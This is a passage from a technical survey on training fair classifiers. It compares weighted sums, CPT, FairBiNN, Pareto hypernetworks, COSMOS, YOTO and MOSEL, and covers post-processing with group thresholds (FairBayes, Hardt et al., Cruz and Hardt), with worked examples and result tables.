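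Du and colleagues tested both on text classifiers and then proposed their own method, CPT, in which the developer specifies the ratio of fairness loss to prediction loss that the finished model should have. A target of (2, 1) favours accuracy because it lets the fairness loss be twice the prediction loss, whereas weights of (2, 1) on the same losses would favour fairness.

CPT measures how far the current losses are from the target with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of proportions. Training has two stages:

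- **Correction:** while the divergence is above a threshold (0.002 in their experiments), train only on the loss that is too large for the target ratio.
- **Joint descent:** once it is below the threshold, apply the MGDA calculation to three objectives, namely the two losses and the divergence itself.

If the two losses are equal and the target is (2, 1), the divergence is about 0.06, so CPT trains on the prediction loss alone until the fairness loss is nearly twice the prediction loss. For a target of (1, 1), the threshold allows the losses to differ by about 13%.

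Noise is a particular problem for this kind of method because the gradients determine the weights as well as the step. Du and colleagues used batches of 128 comments from the Jigsaw data. Their training set had about 19,000 comments, of which 183 were toxic comments that mentioned Asian people, so about 29% of batches would contain none of these. CPT deals with this in two ways. It keeps a moving average of each gradient,

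Gₖ = βGₖ₋₁ + (1 − β)∇L

and uses the average in the MGDA calculation. With β = 0.8, the average covers roughly the last five batches, or about six such comments. CPT also ignores the gradients of parameters whose current values are small, and leaves those parameters unchanged in that step. Du and colleagues argue that these many small parameters mostly add noise to the products between gradients.

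The moving average reduces variance but does not remove the bias from taking an absolute value within each batch. It also adds a setting to tune, β. Raising β for the fairness gradient from 0.80 to 0.88, with everything else unchanged, lowered the fairness loss but raised the prediction loss.

On the training data, CPT followed all six target ratios closely. ParetoMTL's solutions gathered in two regions. Du and colleagues suggest that it uses the preference vectors only to choose a starting point and then drifts. EPO reached lower losses than CPT on the two accuracy-heavy targets but missed the fairness-heavy ones. On test data, EPO lost this advantage, although its hypervolume was almost as high as CPT's.

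CPT compares less favourably with a plain weighted sum than the steering results suggest. The table gives test accuracy in per cent and an equalised odds gap, which is the sum of the differences over all groups. BiasBios is a set of short biographies, and the task is to predict which of five medical occupations a person has, with gender as the sensitive attribute.

| Data and target | Weighted sum: accuracy | Weighted sum: gap | CPT: accuracy | CPT: gap |
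|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw (2, 1) | 74.8 | 7.4 | 73.2 | 7.9 |
| Jigsaw (1, 1) | 74.4 | 5.9 | 72.1 | 3.5 |
| Jigsaw (1, 3) | 50.8 | 0.1 | 69.8 | 2.6 |
| BiasBios (2, 1) | 91.2 | 9.3 | 88.0 | 7.9 |
| BiasBios (1, 1) | 91.1 | 8.7 | 85.3 | 7.8 |
| BiasBios (1, 3) | 90.6 | 7.4 | 75.8 | 4.3 |

On Jigsaw, CPT found useful models with small gaps. The weighted sum's most fairness-heavy setting produced a classifier no better than guessing, and its next most fairness-heavy setting left a gap of 5.1. A weight between those two might have produced a useful model with a smaller gap, but the experiments did not include one. On BiasBios, the weighted-sum model at (1, 3) dominates CPT's models at (2, 1) and (1, 1). CPT reached a smaller gap on that dataset, but lost about 15 points of accuracy. A developer who needs a specific ratio of losses has a reason to use CPT, but one who only wants good models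 should try the weighted sum first.

### Separate layers for accuracy and fairness

Yazdani-Jahromi, Rajabi and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Bilevel Neural Network (FairBiNN)*, keep the two losses separate by dividing the network's layers into accuracy layers and fairness layers. Each round of training updates the accuracy layers on one batch to lower the prediction loss, then updates the fairness layers on another batch to lower the fairness loss. To get models with different trade-offs, the developer varies the learning rate of the fairness layers instead of λ. On Adult, an epoch took 0.62 seconds, compared with 0.60 for a weighted sum on the same network. In their plots for Adult and for a set of health insurance records, FairBiNN was more accurate than the weighted sum at the same demographic parity gap.

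The FairBiNN paper also presents a proof that the result is Pareto optimal, but its assumptions are too strong to rely on. It assumes that any update that lowers the fairness loss also lowers the prediction loss, in which case there would be no trade-off to manage. At a point where training comes to rest, the accuracy layers can no longer lower the prediction loss R, and the fairness layers can no longer lower the fairness loss U. But changing the accuracy layers could usually still lower U, and changing the fairness layers could lower R. A small step that made both changes would lower both losses, so the resting point is not even Pareto stationary in general. The learning rates also don't affect where these resting points lie. They set the balance between accuracy and fairness only because training is noisy and ends early. FairBiNN may still work well, but the evidence for that comes from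 its measured results rather than the theorem.

### Several models from a single run

All these methods discard most of the intermediate networks produced during training, but Padh and colleagues keep some of them. They train one network with MGDA on normalised gradients, evaluate it after each epoch, and add a copy to an archive if no model already there dominates it. One run therefore yields an estimated front. To choose a single model, they evaluate the archived models on validation data and take the one closest to the ideal point. They use the test data only for that model.

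The archive requires one evaluation per epoch and some disk space, and it works just as well with a weighted sum or any other training method. Its weakness is that it holds only models that the training run produced. If the network moves quickly to one part of the front and stays there, the archive will contain a cluster of models near that part and some half-trained models from the early epochs.

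When a new model enters the archive, the developer should also delete the older models that it dominates. A network that has barely started training may predict the same class for every input. Its fairness gap is then zero, so no model with a positive gap can dominate it. It may therefore stay in the archive to the end and make the front look longer without adding a useful trade-off. Removing any model that is no more accurate than the best constant prediction solves this.

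### Costs and typical failures

Training a separate network for each weight is slow, but the runs are easy to do in parallel. Wei and Niethammer report about half an hour per network on fairly weak machines. At that rate, training with fifteen weights on one split would take seven and a half hours in sequence, and their full 1,500 runs come to about 750 machine-hours per setting. Methods that need a separate gradient for each loss take longer per run. Celik and colleagues timed several on CelebA, where MGDA took 3.0 times as long as one run with equal weights. PCGrad, which removes the conflicting part of each gradient, took 9.8 times as long as that single run to cover five preference vectors, while five weighted-sum runs would have taken about five times as long.

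Evenly spaced weights rarely give models that are evenly spaced along the Pareto front. Suppose the true front is the smooth, convex curve U = (1 − R)². Minimising the weighted sum (1 − λ)R + λU along it gives R = 1 − (1 − λ)/(2λ), or R = 0 for any λ below one third. Chebyshev scalarisation instead selects the point where (1 − λ)R = λU.

| λ | Weighted sum: R | Weighted sum: U | Chebyshev: R | Chebyshev: U |
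|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| 0.3 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 0.7 | 0.79 | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| 0.9 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.72 | 0.08 |

Two of the five weighted-sum runs return the same model, and two others lie close together at the fair end. The Chebyshev runs are much better spread, which is probably the best reason to use them on a convex front. With real losses, Wei and Niethammer still got clusters of models from evenly spaced weights. They switched to roughly logarithmic spacing, but many weights still produced nearly identical networks. It is safer to train a few models, find the widest gap between neighbours on the front, and choose the next weight between theirs.

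Many runs also end in dominated models. Liu and Vicente found that 70–80% of the models from the ε-constraint method were dominated, even though the problem was convex and a standard solver handled each run. With neural networks, random initial weights and batches lead to more dominated models. A dominated model may only mean that one run went badly, so a developer should repeat the run at the same trade-off weight with another random seed before drawing conclusions about that trade-off.

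A model can be on the Pareto front for error and gap even when another model would serve one group better without harming the other. Tanji and colleagues trained logistic regressions on three samples of the ACS employment task with an increasing penalty for violating individual fairness, which is a different criterion from the group gaps. When they plotted the prediction loss for men against the loss for women, the penalised models were well away from the front of these two losses. In Du and colleagues' experiments on small samples of BiasBios, moving from an accuracy-heavy to a fairness-heavy target cut the true positive rate for surgeons from 0.5 for men and 0.4 for women to 0.1 for both. The gap closed because the classifier now missed about 90% of surgeons of both sexes. Reporting each group's error alongside the gap would expose this.

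Finally, each new trade-off requires another training run. Suppose a regulator limits the demographic parity gap to 0.10, and the lender's trained models have gaps of 0.12 and 0.04. To get a model with a gap of 0.10, the lender must train again, probably several times, because nobody knows in advance which λ will produce that gap.

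## Training one network that covers the whole front

With a single network that covered every balance between accuracy and fairness, the lender could find a model with a gap of 0.10 without retraining. The network takes as input an applicant's features x and a preference vector r = (r₁, r₂), whose entries sum to one and weight the prediction loss R and the fairness loss U. Each training step draws a new r at random, feeds it to the network with a mini-batch, and updates the network to lower r₁R + r₂U. After training, the lender runs the network on validation data with, say, 100 values of r, measures the error and gap for each, and keeps the value that gives a gap of 0.10.

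In *You Only Train Once*, Dosovitskiy and Djolonga proposed a general version of this idea, loss-conditional training, for tasks such as image compression. Dosovitskiy (2020) explains in *Optimizing Multiple Loss Functions with Loss-Conditional Training* that networks trained with different weights on the same losses solve closely related problems, so they could share much of what they learn.

In his description, every training example gets its own random weights r. Fairness training instead needs the same r for every example in a batch, because a fairness gap compares averages over two groups. If some applicants were scored with an accuracy-heavy r and others with a fairness-heavy one, the measured gap would be that of a mixture of models that nobody would deploy.

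### Drawing the preferences

The usual source of random preferences is the Dirichlet distribution, which produces positive weights that add up to one. With two losses its density is

p(r) ∝ r₁^(α₁ − 1) · r₂^(α₂ − 1)

and the average weight on loss i is αᵢ/(α₁ + α₂). When α₁ = α₂ = 1, every balance is equally likely. Smaller values push the draws towards the two ends, and larger values pull them towards equal weights.

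| α₁ = α₂ | Draws with more than 0.9 of the weight on one loss |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 41% |
| 1.0 | 20% |
| 1.2 | 15% |

Fairness experiments mostly use values of α below one, because a network that rarely trains on extreme preferences learns the ends of the front badly. When Celik and colleagues raised α from 0.5 to 1.2 in the weighted-sum version of their method on Adult, the fairest model's gap rose from 0.009 to 0.030.

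It is easy to assign unequal α values to the wrong losses. On the Default data, Ruchte and Grabocka set α₁ = 0.1 and α₂ = 0.5, and describe this as sampling more often near the cross-entropy end. That is true only if cross-entropy is the second loss in their code. If it is the first, as in the order they list the losses, its average weight is 0.1/0.6 ≈ 0.17 and most draws favour fairness. Printing a few draws before reusing someone else's settings shows which loss they favour.

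Few training steps use preferences from any one region, so the method relies on training at one preference to also improve results at nearby ones. With 50 epochs on Adult, batches of 256 and α = 0.5, training takes about 6,700 steps, and only about 430 of them use an r within 0.05 of equal weights.

### Pareto HyperNetworks: generating the weights

*Learning the Pareto Front with HyperNetworks* (Navon, Shamsian and colleagues, 2020) uses two networks. The hypernetwork takes only r as input and outputs all the weights θ of the target network, which classifies people in the ordinary way. Training adjusts only the hypernetwork's parameters φ. Each step draws r, computes θ = h(r; φ), runs the target network on a mini-batch, and passes the gradient of the losses back through θ to φ.

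One version, PHN-LS, minimises the weighted sum r₁R + r₂U, averaged over the random draws of r. The other, PHN-EPO, aims for a model with r₁R = r₂U, so a vector of (0.8, 0.2) should give a fairness loss four times the prediction loss. It gets its weights at each step from EPO, the ray-following method, which requires solving a small linear program each time.

The fairness experiments minimized three losses: one for prediction, one for the gap in false positive rates, and one for the gap in false negative rates. On the Adult dataset, PHN-LS trained in 1.1 minutes and PHN-EPO in 1.8. Training ten separate weighted-sum networks took 9.0 minutes, and training ten EPO networks took 15.5.

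Navon and colleagues also scored how closely the losses matched the requested ratio, with 1 for an exact match. On Adult, PHN-EPO scored 0.70 and PHN-LS scored 0.29. The ten separate weighted-sum networks scored 0.11, so the poor match comes from the weighted sum, not from sharing one network.

The hypernetworks' hypervolume was at least as high as that of the separate networks on Adult, Default and Bank. Navon and colleagues suggest that sharing weights across preferences improves the models. But they tuned the hypernetworks for hypervolume on validation data, while they tuned the other methods to make the losses match a single preference as closely as possible. Some of the advantage may come from this difference in tuning.

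The main drawback of a hypernetwork is its size. In Ruchte and Grabocka's comparison, the hypernetwork for Adult had 716,000 parameters, while the target network has about 6,900 weights. These figures are consistent with a last hidden layer of 100 units, which requires 101 parameters to generate each target weight. Navon and colleagues used 25 units in their fairness experiments, which would reduce the total on Adult to about 180,000.

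For ResNet18, an image network with 11.4 million weights, the same design with 100 units would need over a billion parameters. Navon and colleagues avoid this by generating the weights in chunks. The hypernetwork takes r and a learned code for each chunk as input, so the same output layers can produce many different chunks. On small composite images of digits or clothing, chunked hypernetworks matched or beat the hypervolume of five separate ResNet18s with as little as about a fiftieth of the trainable parameters.

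### COSMOS: adding the preference to the input

Ruchte and Grabocka's method, COSMOS, has no second network. It appends r to the applicant's features as if it were two more columns of data. The training loop for one prediction loss and one fairness loss is:

```
repeat for each step:
    draw r = (r1, r2) from Dirichlet(0.5, 0.5)
    draw a mini-batch of features x, groups s, labels y
    z = network(x with r appended)      # same r for the whole batch
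    R = cross_entropy(z, y)
    U = fairness_loss(z, s, y)
    weighted = r1 * R + r2 * U
    cosine   = weighted / (length(r) * length((R, U)))
    loss     = weighted - lam * cosine
    take one gradient step on loss
```

In the first layer, each hidden unit computes w·x + v·r + b, so the preference r only shifts the unit's bias. With 60 hidden units and two preferences, this adds 120 parameters, bringing the network for the Adult dataset to about 7,000. It still took 31 seconds to train, compared with 23 for the far larger PHN-LS hypernetwork. Ruchte and Grabocka attribute this to GPUs running tiny networks inefficiently, so parameter count is a poor predictor of training time at this scale.

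The small overhead matters more on larger networks. COSMOS took 3.30 hours to train an image network with about 18 million parameters on CelebA, 7% more than the 3.08 hours for a network with a single objective. The two objectives were to recognise an oval face and a pointy nose, so this test had no fairness loss. At equal weights, COSMOS had an average error of 25.3%, compared with 24.7% for networks trained on one attribute each.

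In contrast to that small loss of accuracy, Lieberman, Ravindran and colleagues (2024) found that one network trained over a range of loss settings, on data in which one class is rare, matched several separate models and improved overall performance. Sharing a network can evidently help or hurt, depending on the task.

The last term of the COSMOS loss is meant to counter the narrow front that weighted sums tend to give. It rewards a small angle between r and the pair of losses (R, U), so that different preferences lead to different points. Without this term, COSMOS minimises the same average as PHN-LS. On the composite image datasets, the front widened as the penalty weight λ increased. On the fairness datasets the penalty mattered less, and Ruchte and Grabocka set λ to only 0.01.

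A low value is sensible for fairness because the penalty can work against the weighted sum. Suppose r = (0.2, 0.8), which puts most of the weight on reducing unfairness. The angle is zero when the losses have the same ratio as r, meaning a fairness loss four times the prediction loss. If the current losses are R = 0.5 and U = 0.05, moving towards that ratio means making the model less fair. The gradient of the whole COSMOS loss is still a weighted sum of the two gradients, but with different weights:

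| λ | Effective weight on R | Effective weight on U |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.39 | −1.06 |

At λ = 1, each training step at this preference would increase unfairness. A developer who raises λ to widen the front should therefore check that preferences with more weight on fairness still give fairer models.

### YOTO: scaling the hidden layers

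You Only Train Once (YOTO) puts the preference inside the network. Taufiq and colleagues adapted it to fairness. They draw a random penalty weight λ, which here means the weight on fairness and not the COSMOS penalty, and minimise

cross-entropy + λ × fairness loss

averaged over the draws. The value of λ enters through feature-wise linear modulation (FiLM). If z is the output of a hidden layer, a FiLM layer replaces it with

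z′ = γ(λ) ⊙ z + β(λ)

where ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, and small trainable functions compute the scales γ and shifts β from λ. If one hidden feature is a good proxy for sex, for instance, the network can learn a scale near 1 for it when λ is small and near 0 when λ is large. COSMOS can only shift the inputs to its first hidden units, so it has to produce such an effect less directly, by switching units on or off.

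Across experiments on tables, images and text, YOTO took about 105 minutes to train, compared with about 100 minutes for an ordinary network. Tracing a trade-off curve took 40 ordinary networks, so on one machine YOTO reduces the training time from nearly three days to under two hours. A lender that needs only one or two trade-offs saves little or no time.

### MOSEL: two parts and two learning rates

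MOSEL, the method of Celik and colleagues, cuts the network in two. The lower part, with weights θ, turns the input into a representation and never sees r. The upper part, with weights φ, receives the representation and r and makes the prediction. Both minimise the same loss, either the weighted sum or the smoothed Chebyshev version. Each step draws one r, makes one forward and one backward pass, and updates the two parts with different learning rates:

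- θ ← θ − η_θ ∇_θ loss
- φ ← φ − η_φ ∇_φ loss, with η_φ smaller than η_θ

Celik and colleagues describe the upper part as the leader in a game and the lower part as a follower that adapts quickly to the leader. They usually set the follower's rate to ten times the leader's. On Adult, ratios from 2 to 20 gave similar fronts, but a ratio of 100 raised the fairest model's gap from 0.010 to 0.040.

On tabular data, MOSEL joins r to the representation just before the second layer. That layer has 25 units, so MOSEL adds 2 × 25 = 50 parameters on Adult, against 120 for COSMOS. On images, a FiLM layer at the cut adds six parameters per channel when there are two losses. On CelebA, this adds 672 parameters in a network of 17.5 million, and training took no measurable extra time. As with COSMOS, the CelebA test involved recognising two attributes, not fairness. For a small image network whose representation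 has 720 entries, the same formula gives 4,320 extra parameters, a tenth of the network's original size and six times what COSMOS adds.

On Adult, both MOSEL and COSMOS took about 1.2 times as long as an ordinary classifier. The jobs ran on whatever machines the cluster assigned, so small differences between the reported times mean little.

### Whether every preference gets a good model

An exact minimiser of a weighted sum with positive weights is Pareto optimal, but a shared network is trained to minimise an average of many such sums. Even when that average is as low as the network allows, the weighted sum at a particular r may not be.

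This cannot happen if the network is flexible enough to match the best separate model at every preference. If such a network could do better over some range of preferences, it could improve there without changing its behaviour elsewhere, which would lower the average loss. Dosovitskiy and Djolonga proved that, given enough capacity, loss-conditional training does as well as separate training. Taufiq and colleagues concede that this assumption may be hard to verify in practice.

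A problem with two parameters illustrates what can happen without enough capacity. Let θ be shared across preferences, let φ depend on r, and let the losses be

R = (θ − 1)² + (φ − 1)²
U = (θ + 1)² + (φ + 1)²

For r = (0.9, 0.1) the best choice is θ = φ = 0.8, and for r = (0.1, 0.9) it is θ = φ = −0.8. But only φ can change with r, so if the draws of r are symmetric, training settles at θ = 0 and φ = r₁ − r₂. At r = (0.9, 0.1) this gives R = 1.04 and U = 4.24. Setting both parameters to 0.4 would give R = 0.72 and U = 3.92, which is better on both losses. Although training has converged, the model it returns for this preference is neither Pareto optimal nor even Pareto stationary.

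MOSEL has the same structure, with the lower-layer weights as θ. Celik and colleagues present a theorem that its solutions are Pareto stationary, but the theorem assumes that a single θ minimises the scalarised loss for every r at once. It does not apply when no such θ exists, as in the example above.

The training algorithm also does not search for such weights. It draws one r per batch, so over many batches it lowers the average loss. The two learning rates do not change this, because both parts follow the gradient of the same loss. The rates affect how quickly each part moves and, in a non-convex problem, possibly which solution training reaches, but they do not change where the average gradient is zero. In the example, MOSEL would stop at θ = 0 like any other method. The claim that MOSEL recovers a full front of Pareto stationary models is therefore unproven for the algorithm people would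 run. Navon and colleagues acknowledge the corresponding gap for PHN-LS, noting that the average loss can have local minima where the generated networks are not locally Pareto optimal. They report that training avoided these minima in practice.

The gap may well be small in a real network. Unlike the single number θ, a wide lower layer can compute some features that suit accuracy and others that suit fairness, and the upper layers can select between them according to r. A hypernetwork has even more freedom because every weight can change with r.

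The appendix on MOSEL also contains a theorem about COSMOS. Let L be the vector of losses and ‖L‖ its length. As r puts nearly all its weight on loss i, the points where COSMOS training comes to rest are not Pareto stationary if

λ > ‖L‖² / (‖L‖ − Lᵢ)

The reason is the negative effective weight seen above at λ = 1. When one of the weights is negative, a zero gradient no longer means that the losses are in balance. (The proof assumes that the gradients of the losses conflict in a regular way, and it treats r as fixed.)

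Celik and colleagues cite this as a general weakness of COSMOS, but it hardly affects the fairness experiments. With R = 0.5 and U = 0.05, the limit on λ at the fairness end is about 0.56, far above the 0.01 that Ruchte and Grabocka used. The effective weights stay positive for every r as long as λ ≤ ‖r‖‖L‖. At λ = 0.01, both losses would have to fall below about 0.014 before either weight could turn negative, and cross-entropy on Adult stays well above that. The theorem matters more for the composite images, where λ was as high as 8. If both losses were 0.3, the limit would be about 1.4.

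Since none of these guarantees settles the matter, the practical test is to train a few ordinary networks at fixed weights and see whether they beat the shared one. Taufiq and colleagues did this with two extra networks per curve. The separate networks were better on 2 of 12 curves, both on Adult, for demographic parity and equalised odds. For equalised odds, 54% of a larger set of separate networks had smaller gaps than the confidence interval around the YOTO curve allowed, and for demographic parity 25% did. (An appendix table also gives 80% for equalised odds on COMPAS, but the text reports that YOTO did better than the separate networks there, so the figure may be a misprint.)

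Adult is the most-used dataset in the field, so this case is not rare. Still, two extra runs take little compute compared with forty, and they show whether the shared network loses accuracy or fairness.

### How failure shows

In the simplest failure, the network's output hardly depends on r. One can detect this by running the same validation data with r = (0.95, 0.05) and r = (0.05, 0.95) and counting how many decisions change. If almost none do, but two networks trained separately at those weights clearly differ, the shared network has not learned to use the preference.

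Celik and colleagues ran into this problem on tabular data when they cut the network just before its last layer. They attributed it to too little capacity in the upper part. If the preference r joins the representation z at the last layer, the score is w·z + v·r + b, so r adds the same amount to every applicant's score. This moves the approval threshold but cannot change how applicants rank. Cutting one layer earlier solved the problem. For deep networks, they recommend giving the last 20–25% of the blocks to the upper part.

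A narrow front is harder to recognise, because every model on it may be good. The error and gap change with r, but the ends of the front don't extend as far as they would with separately trained networks. The weighted sum itself causes some clustering, as it does with separate networks. The remedies specific to a shared network are lowering α so that extreme preferences come up more often, raising λ in COSMOS with the caution above, and bringing MOSEL's two learning rates closer together.

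In the worst case the front collapses to almost a single point. Celik and colleagues varied α on COMPAS and recorded the smallest gap that the weighted-sum version of MOSEL could reach:

| α | Gap of the most accurate model | Gap of the fairest model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.334 | 0.007 |
| 0.8 | 0.334 | 0.169 |
| 1.2 | 0.335 | 0.324 |

At α = 1.2, asking for fairness made almost no difference. The Chebyshev version still brought the gap below 0.01 at all three settings, so changing the scalarisation is another possible remedy.

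The COMPAS figures look odd, though. The most accurate model had an error of only 0.02 (an accuracy of 0.98), whereas the curves that Taufiq and colleagues compared on this dataset lay at accuracies around 0.62 to 0.66. One of the input columns probably reveals the label. A classifier that accurate should also have a small equal opportunity gap, because it finds nearly all the actual positives in both groups. Dividing by the total number of people, as in the loss that Ruchte and Grabocka print, could still produce a gap of 0.33, since most of the defendants are men. The collapse does show what a high α can do, but the size of the trade-off is not good evidence about COMPAS.

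COSMOS collapsed on FairFace, where the task was to predict gender with race as the sensitive attribute. Of 25 preferences, only about two gave models that no other COSMOS model dominated on test data, compared with about eleven for MOSEL. The theorem about COSMOS probably doesn't explain this, because the penalty weight was 0.1, and at that value an effective weight can turn negative only if both losses are below about 0.14. The way COSMOS feeds r to an image network, as extra channels of the image, may matter more. On FairFace, these channels had to influence the output of a 34-layer network pretrained without them. COSMOS did produce a well-spread front with a pretrained network on CelebA, but with a penalty weight of 3.

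A wide front can be misleading too. On a sample of online comments, MOSEL's front ran from 92.2% accuracy with a gap of 0.037 to 88.7% accuracy with a gap of zero. Accuracy at the fair end stayed within 0.02 percentage points of 88.7% wherever Celik and colleagues cut the network, which suggests that the model there labels every comment as non-toxic. On FairFace, the fairest model in one configuration had a cross-entropy of 0.73, worse than the 0.69 of a network that gives everyone a probability of 0.5. When sweeping r, the developer should record the share of positive predictions in each group along with the error and the gap. If both shares reach 0% or 100%, the sweep has reached a constant classifier, and preferences beyond that point give the lender no new options.

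## Adjusting thresholds and searching configurations instead

Every method so far adds a fairness loss to training. A lender can instead train one network for accuracy alone and then set a different threshold for each group, approving applicants whose predicted probability of repayment is above it. Researchers call this post-processing. Each pair of thresholds gives another model for the set. The lottery that equalised M1's approval rates was a crude version of this, because it approved rejected members of group B at random, whereas a lender with probabilities can start with those most likely to repay.

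### The most accurate classifier for a given gap

Suppose the lender knows each applicant's true probability of repaying, η. Approval is correct with probability η and rejection with probability 1 − η, so approving someone instead of rejecting them adds 2η − 1 correct decisions on average. It also raises the approval rate of that person's group, by more if the group is small.

Let group 1 be the one with the higher approval rate, and let p₁ and p₀ be the groups' shares of all applicants. To limit the demographic parity gap, put a price t on it and maximise accuracy − t × gap. Approving an applicant from group 1 is then worth (2η − 1) − t/p₁, and approving one from group 0 is worth (2η − 1) + t/p₀. The best rule approves whenever the value is positive:

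- group 1: η > 1/2 + t/(2p₁)
- group 0: η > 1/2 − t/(2p₀)

No classifier has a higher value of accuracy − t × gap, so none with an equal or smaller gap is more accurate. *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng, 2022) proves this in general, including the case where many people score exactly at a threshold and a lottery must decide among them.

With shares of 0.67 and 0.33 and t = 0.1, the thresholds are

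0.5 + 0.1/1.34 ≈ 0.575 and 0.5 − 0.1/0.66 ≈ 0.348

The smaller group's threshold moves twice as far because each decision changes that group's approval rate twice as much. Among 1,000 applicants, lowering the larger group's approval rate by one point means rejecting 6.7 people who would repay with probability 0.575, which adds about one mistake. Raising the smaller group's rate by one point means approving 3.3 people who would repay with probability 0.348, which also adds about one mistake. So t is the slope of the Pareto front, and at t = 0.1, removing one more percentage point of the gap lowers accuracy by 0.1 points.

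Joint training with a weighted sum is also meant to minimise error + t × gap, with t as the weight λ. If the probabilities are right and the lender may use the applicant's group when deciding, joint training can do no better than the two thresholds.

### FairBayes

Zeng and colleagues turn the rule into an algorithm called FairBayes:

1. Train an ordinary network to estimate η, with the group as one of its inputs.
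2. Measure the gap with both thresholds at 0.5. If it is within the limit, stop.
3. Otherwise find t by binary search. The gap never rises as t rises, so each trial value halves the range that can contain the answer.
4. Store the two thresholds.

If the smallest group share is 0.33, t lies between 0 and 0.33, and halving that interval ten times locates t to within about 0.0003. If a regulator lowers the limit, the lender needs to repeat only the search.

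On simulated data, where the true optimum can be calculated, FairBayes came within 0.002 of the best possible accuracy at each of four gap limits. The test was favourable because the simulated data suited the logistic regression used to estimate the probabilities. The best possible accuracy was 0.782 at a gap limit of 0.30, 0.772 at 0.20, 0.755 at 0.10 and 0.735 at zero. Each reduction of 0.10 in the limit lowered this accuracy more than the one before, as expected from the threshold rule.

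On Adult, FairBayes with limits of 0, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12 gave test gaps of 0.003, 0.040, 0.078 and 0.116. Its accuracy at the strictest limit was 0.832. Adversarial training reached an accuracy of 0.784 with a gap of 0.072, and a method that trains on a smoothed estimate of the gap reached 0.840 with a gap of 0.054. In Zeng and colleagues' plots, FairBayes had a better trade-off than both methods over the whole range. It produced 50 models along its trade-off curve in 67 seconds, while the smoothed-gap method took 1,415 seconds to produce ten models and adversarial training took 2,279.

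### Equal opportunity and equalised odds

The same argument gives thresholds for equal opportunity. Let q be the share of all applicants who belong to a group and repay. Approving someone in group 1 now raises the true positive rate by η/q₁ on average, and the rule becomes

η > q₁/(2q₁ − t) in group 1 and η > q₀/(2q₀ + t) in group 0

For the lender, q is 0.4 in group A and 0.2 in group B. At t = 0.1 the thresholds are 0.571 and 0.400.

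Hardt and colleagues achieve equal opportunity by drawing an ROC curve for each group. The curve plots a score's true positive rate against its false positive rate as the threshold moves. Any horizontal line across the plot marks a pair of thresholds, one on each curve, with the same true positive rate. The lender picks the line with the lowest total loss. This method needs only the scores, groups and outcomes, so it works on a model that someone else trained.

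A lender that has only M1's yes-or-no decisions must use a lottery. Approving a random two thirds of the rejected applicants in group B raises that group's true positive rate from 70% to 90%, the same as group A's. This corrects 40 wrong rejections but adds about 107 wrong approvals, so the error rises from 0.200 to 0.267. With scores, the lender could start with the applicants most likely to repay and make fewer mistakes.

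Equalised odds requires both groups to be at the same point on the plot. Hardt and colleagues identify every combination of rates that each group can reach when lotteries are allowed, then use a small linear program to find the best point in the overlap. For M1, that point has a true positive rate of 71.4% and a false positive rate of 23.8%. The error is again 0.267, but the lender must withdraw approval by lot from about a fifth of the applicants it approved in group A, which few lenders would want to explain to a customer.

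### Where thresholds fall short

In practice, the network's probabilities are estimates, and they may be overconfident for one group. FairBayes still meets the limit on the data used for the search, because it measures the gap directly, but it loses accuracy by changing too many decisions in one group and too few in the other. The search should also use a large enough sample of data that the network was not trained on. With 200 repayers in group B, for example, the measured true positive rate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

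Group thresholds also require the sensitive attribute at decision time. The lender may not record it, or the law may forbid its use. The thresholds also explicitly treat the groups differently. At 0.575 and 0.348, the lender rejects an applicant from one group with a 50% chance of repaying and approves an applicant from the other with a 40% chance. A jointly trained network can use the attribute only in its training loss and make decisions without it, which is probably the strongest practical reason to train jointly.

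*Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) also raises a theoretical objection, with a case where correcting a trained model for equalised odds does no better than chance. In this case, half of all people have the positive label, group membership matches the label 90% of the time, and one other feature matches it 80% of the time. The most accurate yes-or-no classifier follows group membership alone. Its output contains no information except the group, so any correction that satisfies equalised odds must use no information about the person, and the error is 0.5. A classifier that followed the other feature would satisfy equalised odds with an error of 0.2.

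This failure comes from discarding the probabilities. In the same example, a person in the mostly positive group has a 97% chance of a positive label if the feature is positive and 69% if it is negative. In the other group, the figures are 31% and 3%. Thresholds of 0.8 for the first group and 0.2 for the second would recover the good classifier exactly. Woodworth and colleagues accept that correction works when the original model is close to optimal for squared loss, as Hardt and colleagues had proved. In their second example, the original model is not close to optimal. It is a linear model restricted to very few features, and it keeps group membership but drops the other feature, so thresholds cannot separate people within a group. The practical risk is therefore a first model that is too simple or too heavily regularised.

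### Cruz and Hardt's comparison

*Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, by Cruz and Hardt, tests whether such cases occur in practice. It argues that two errors in earlier comparisons made post-processing look worse than it is. The comparisons often required post-processing to equalize error rates exactly while allowing competing methods some difference, and they often gave the competing methods a stronger base model.

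To remove the first error, they extend the linear program to allow slack. The program selects a point in each group's ROC region to minimise the total loss, with the groups differing by at most r in true positive rate and at most r in false positive rate. A little slack can also make lotteries unnecessary, as in their illustration with r = 0.05.

To address the second error, they introduce unprocessing, which keeps the scores of a model trained for fairness but chooses group thresholds for accuracy alone. Suppose an ordinary model has an accuracy of 0.80 and a large gap, while a fair model has 0.78 and a small gap, so neither dominates the other. If the fair model reaches only 0.79 after unprocessing, its scores are worse than the ordinary model's, and post-processing the ordinary model should do at least as well. If it reaches 0.82, its scores are better and are the ones to post-process.

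For each of the five ACS tasks, they trained 1,000 models, 50 with random settings for each of 20 combinations of algorithm and fairness method. The groups were the four largest race categories. They then varied r for the model with the highest unprocessed validation accuracy. On every task, the resulting curve matched or dominated all 1,000 models on test data, within 95% confidence intervals. The same held with only the two largest groups, and across all 11 evaluations, which covered about 11,000 models.

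When the authors selected a model for each task purely for accuracy, the chosen model on three of the five tasks was a gradient-boosted ensemble trained with a fairness method rather than with ordinary training. They suggest that some fairness methods generalise better partly because they use more computation; one took about ten times as long to train as plain boosting.

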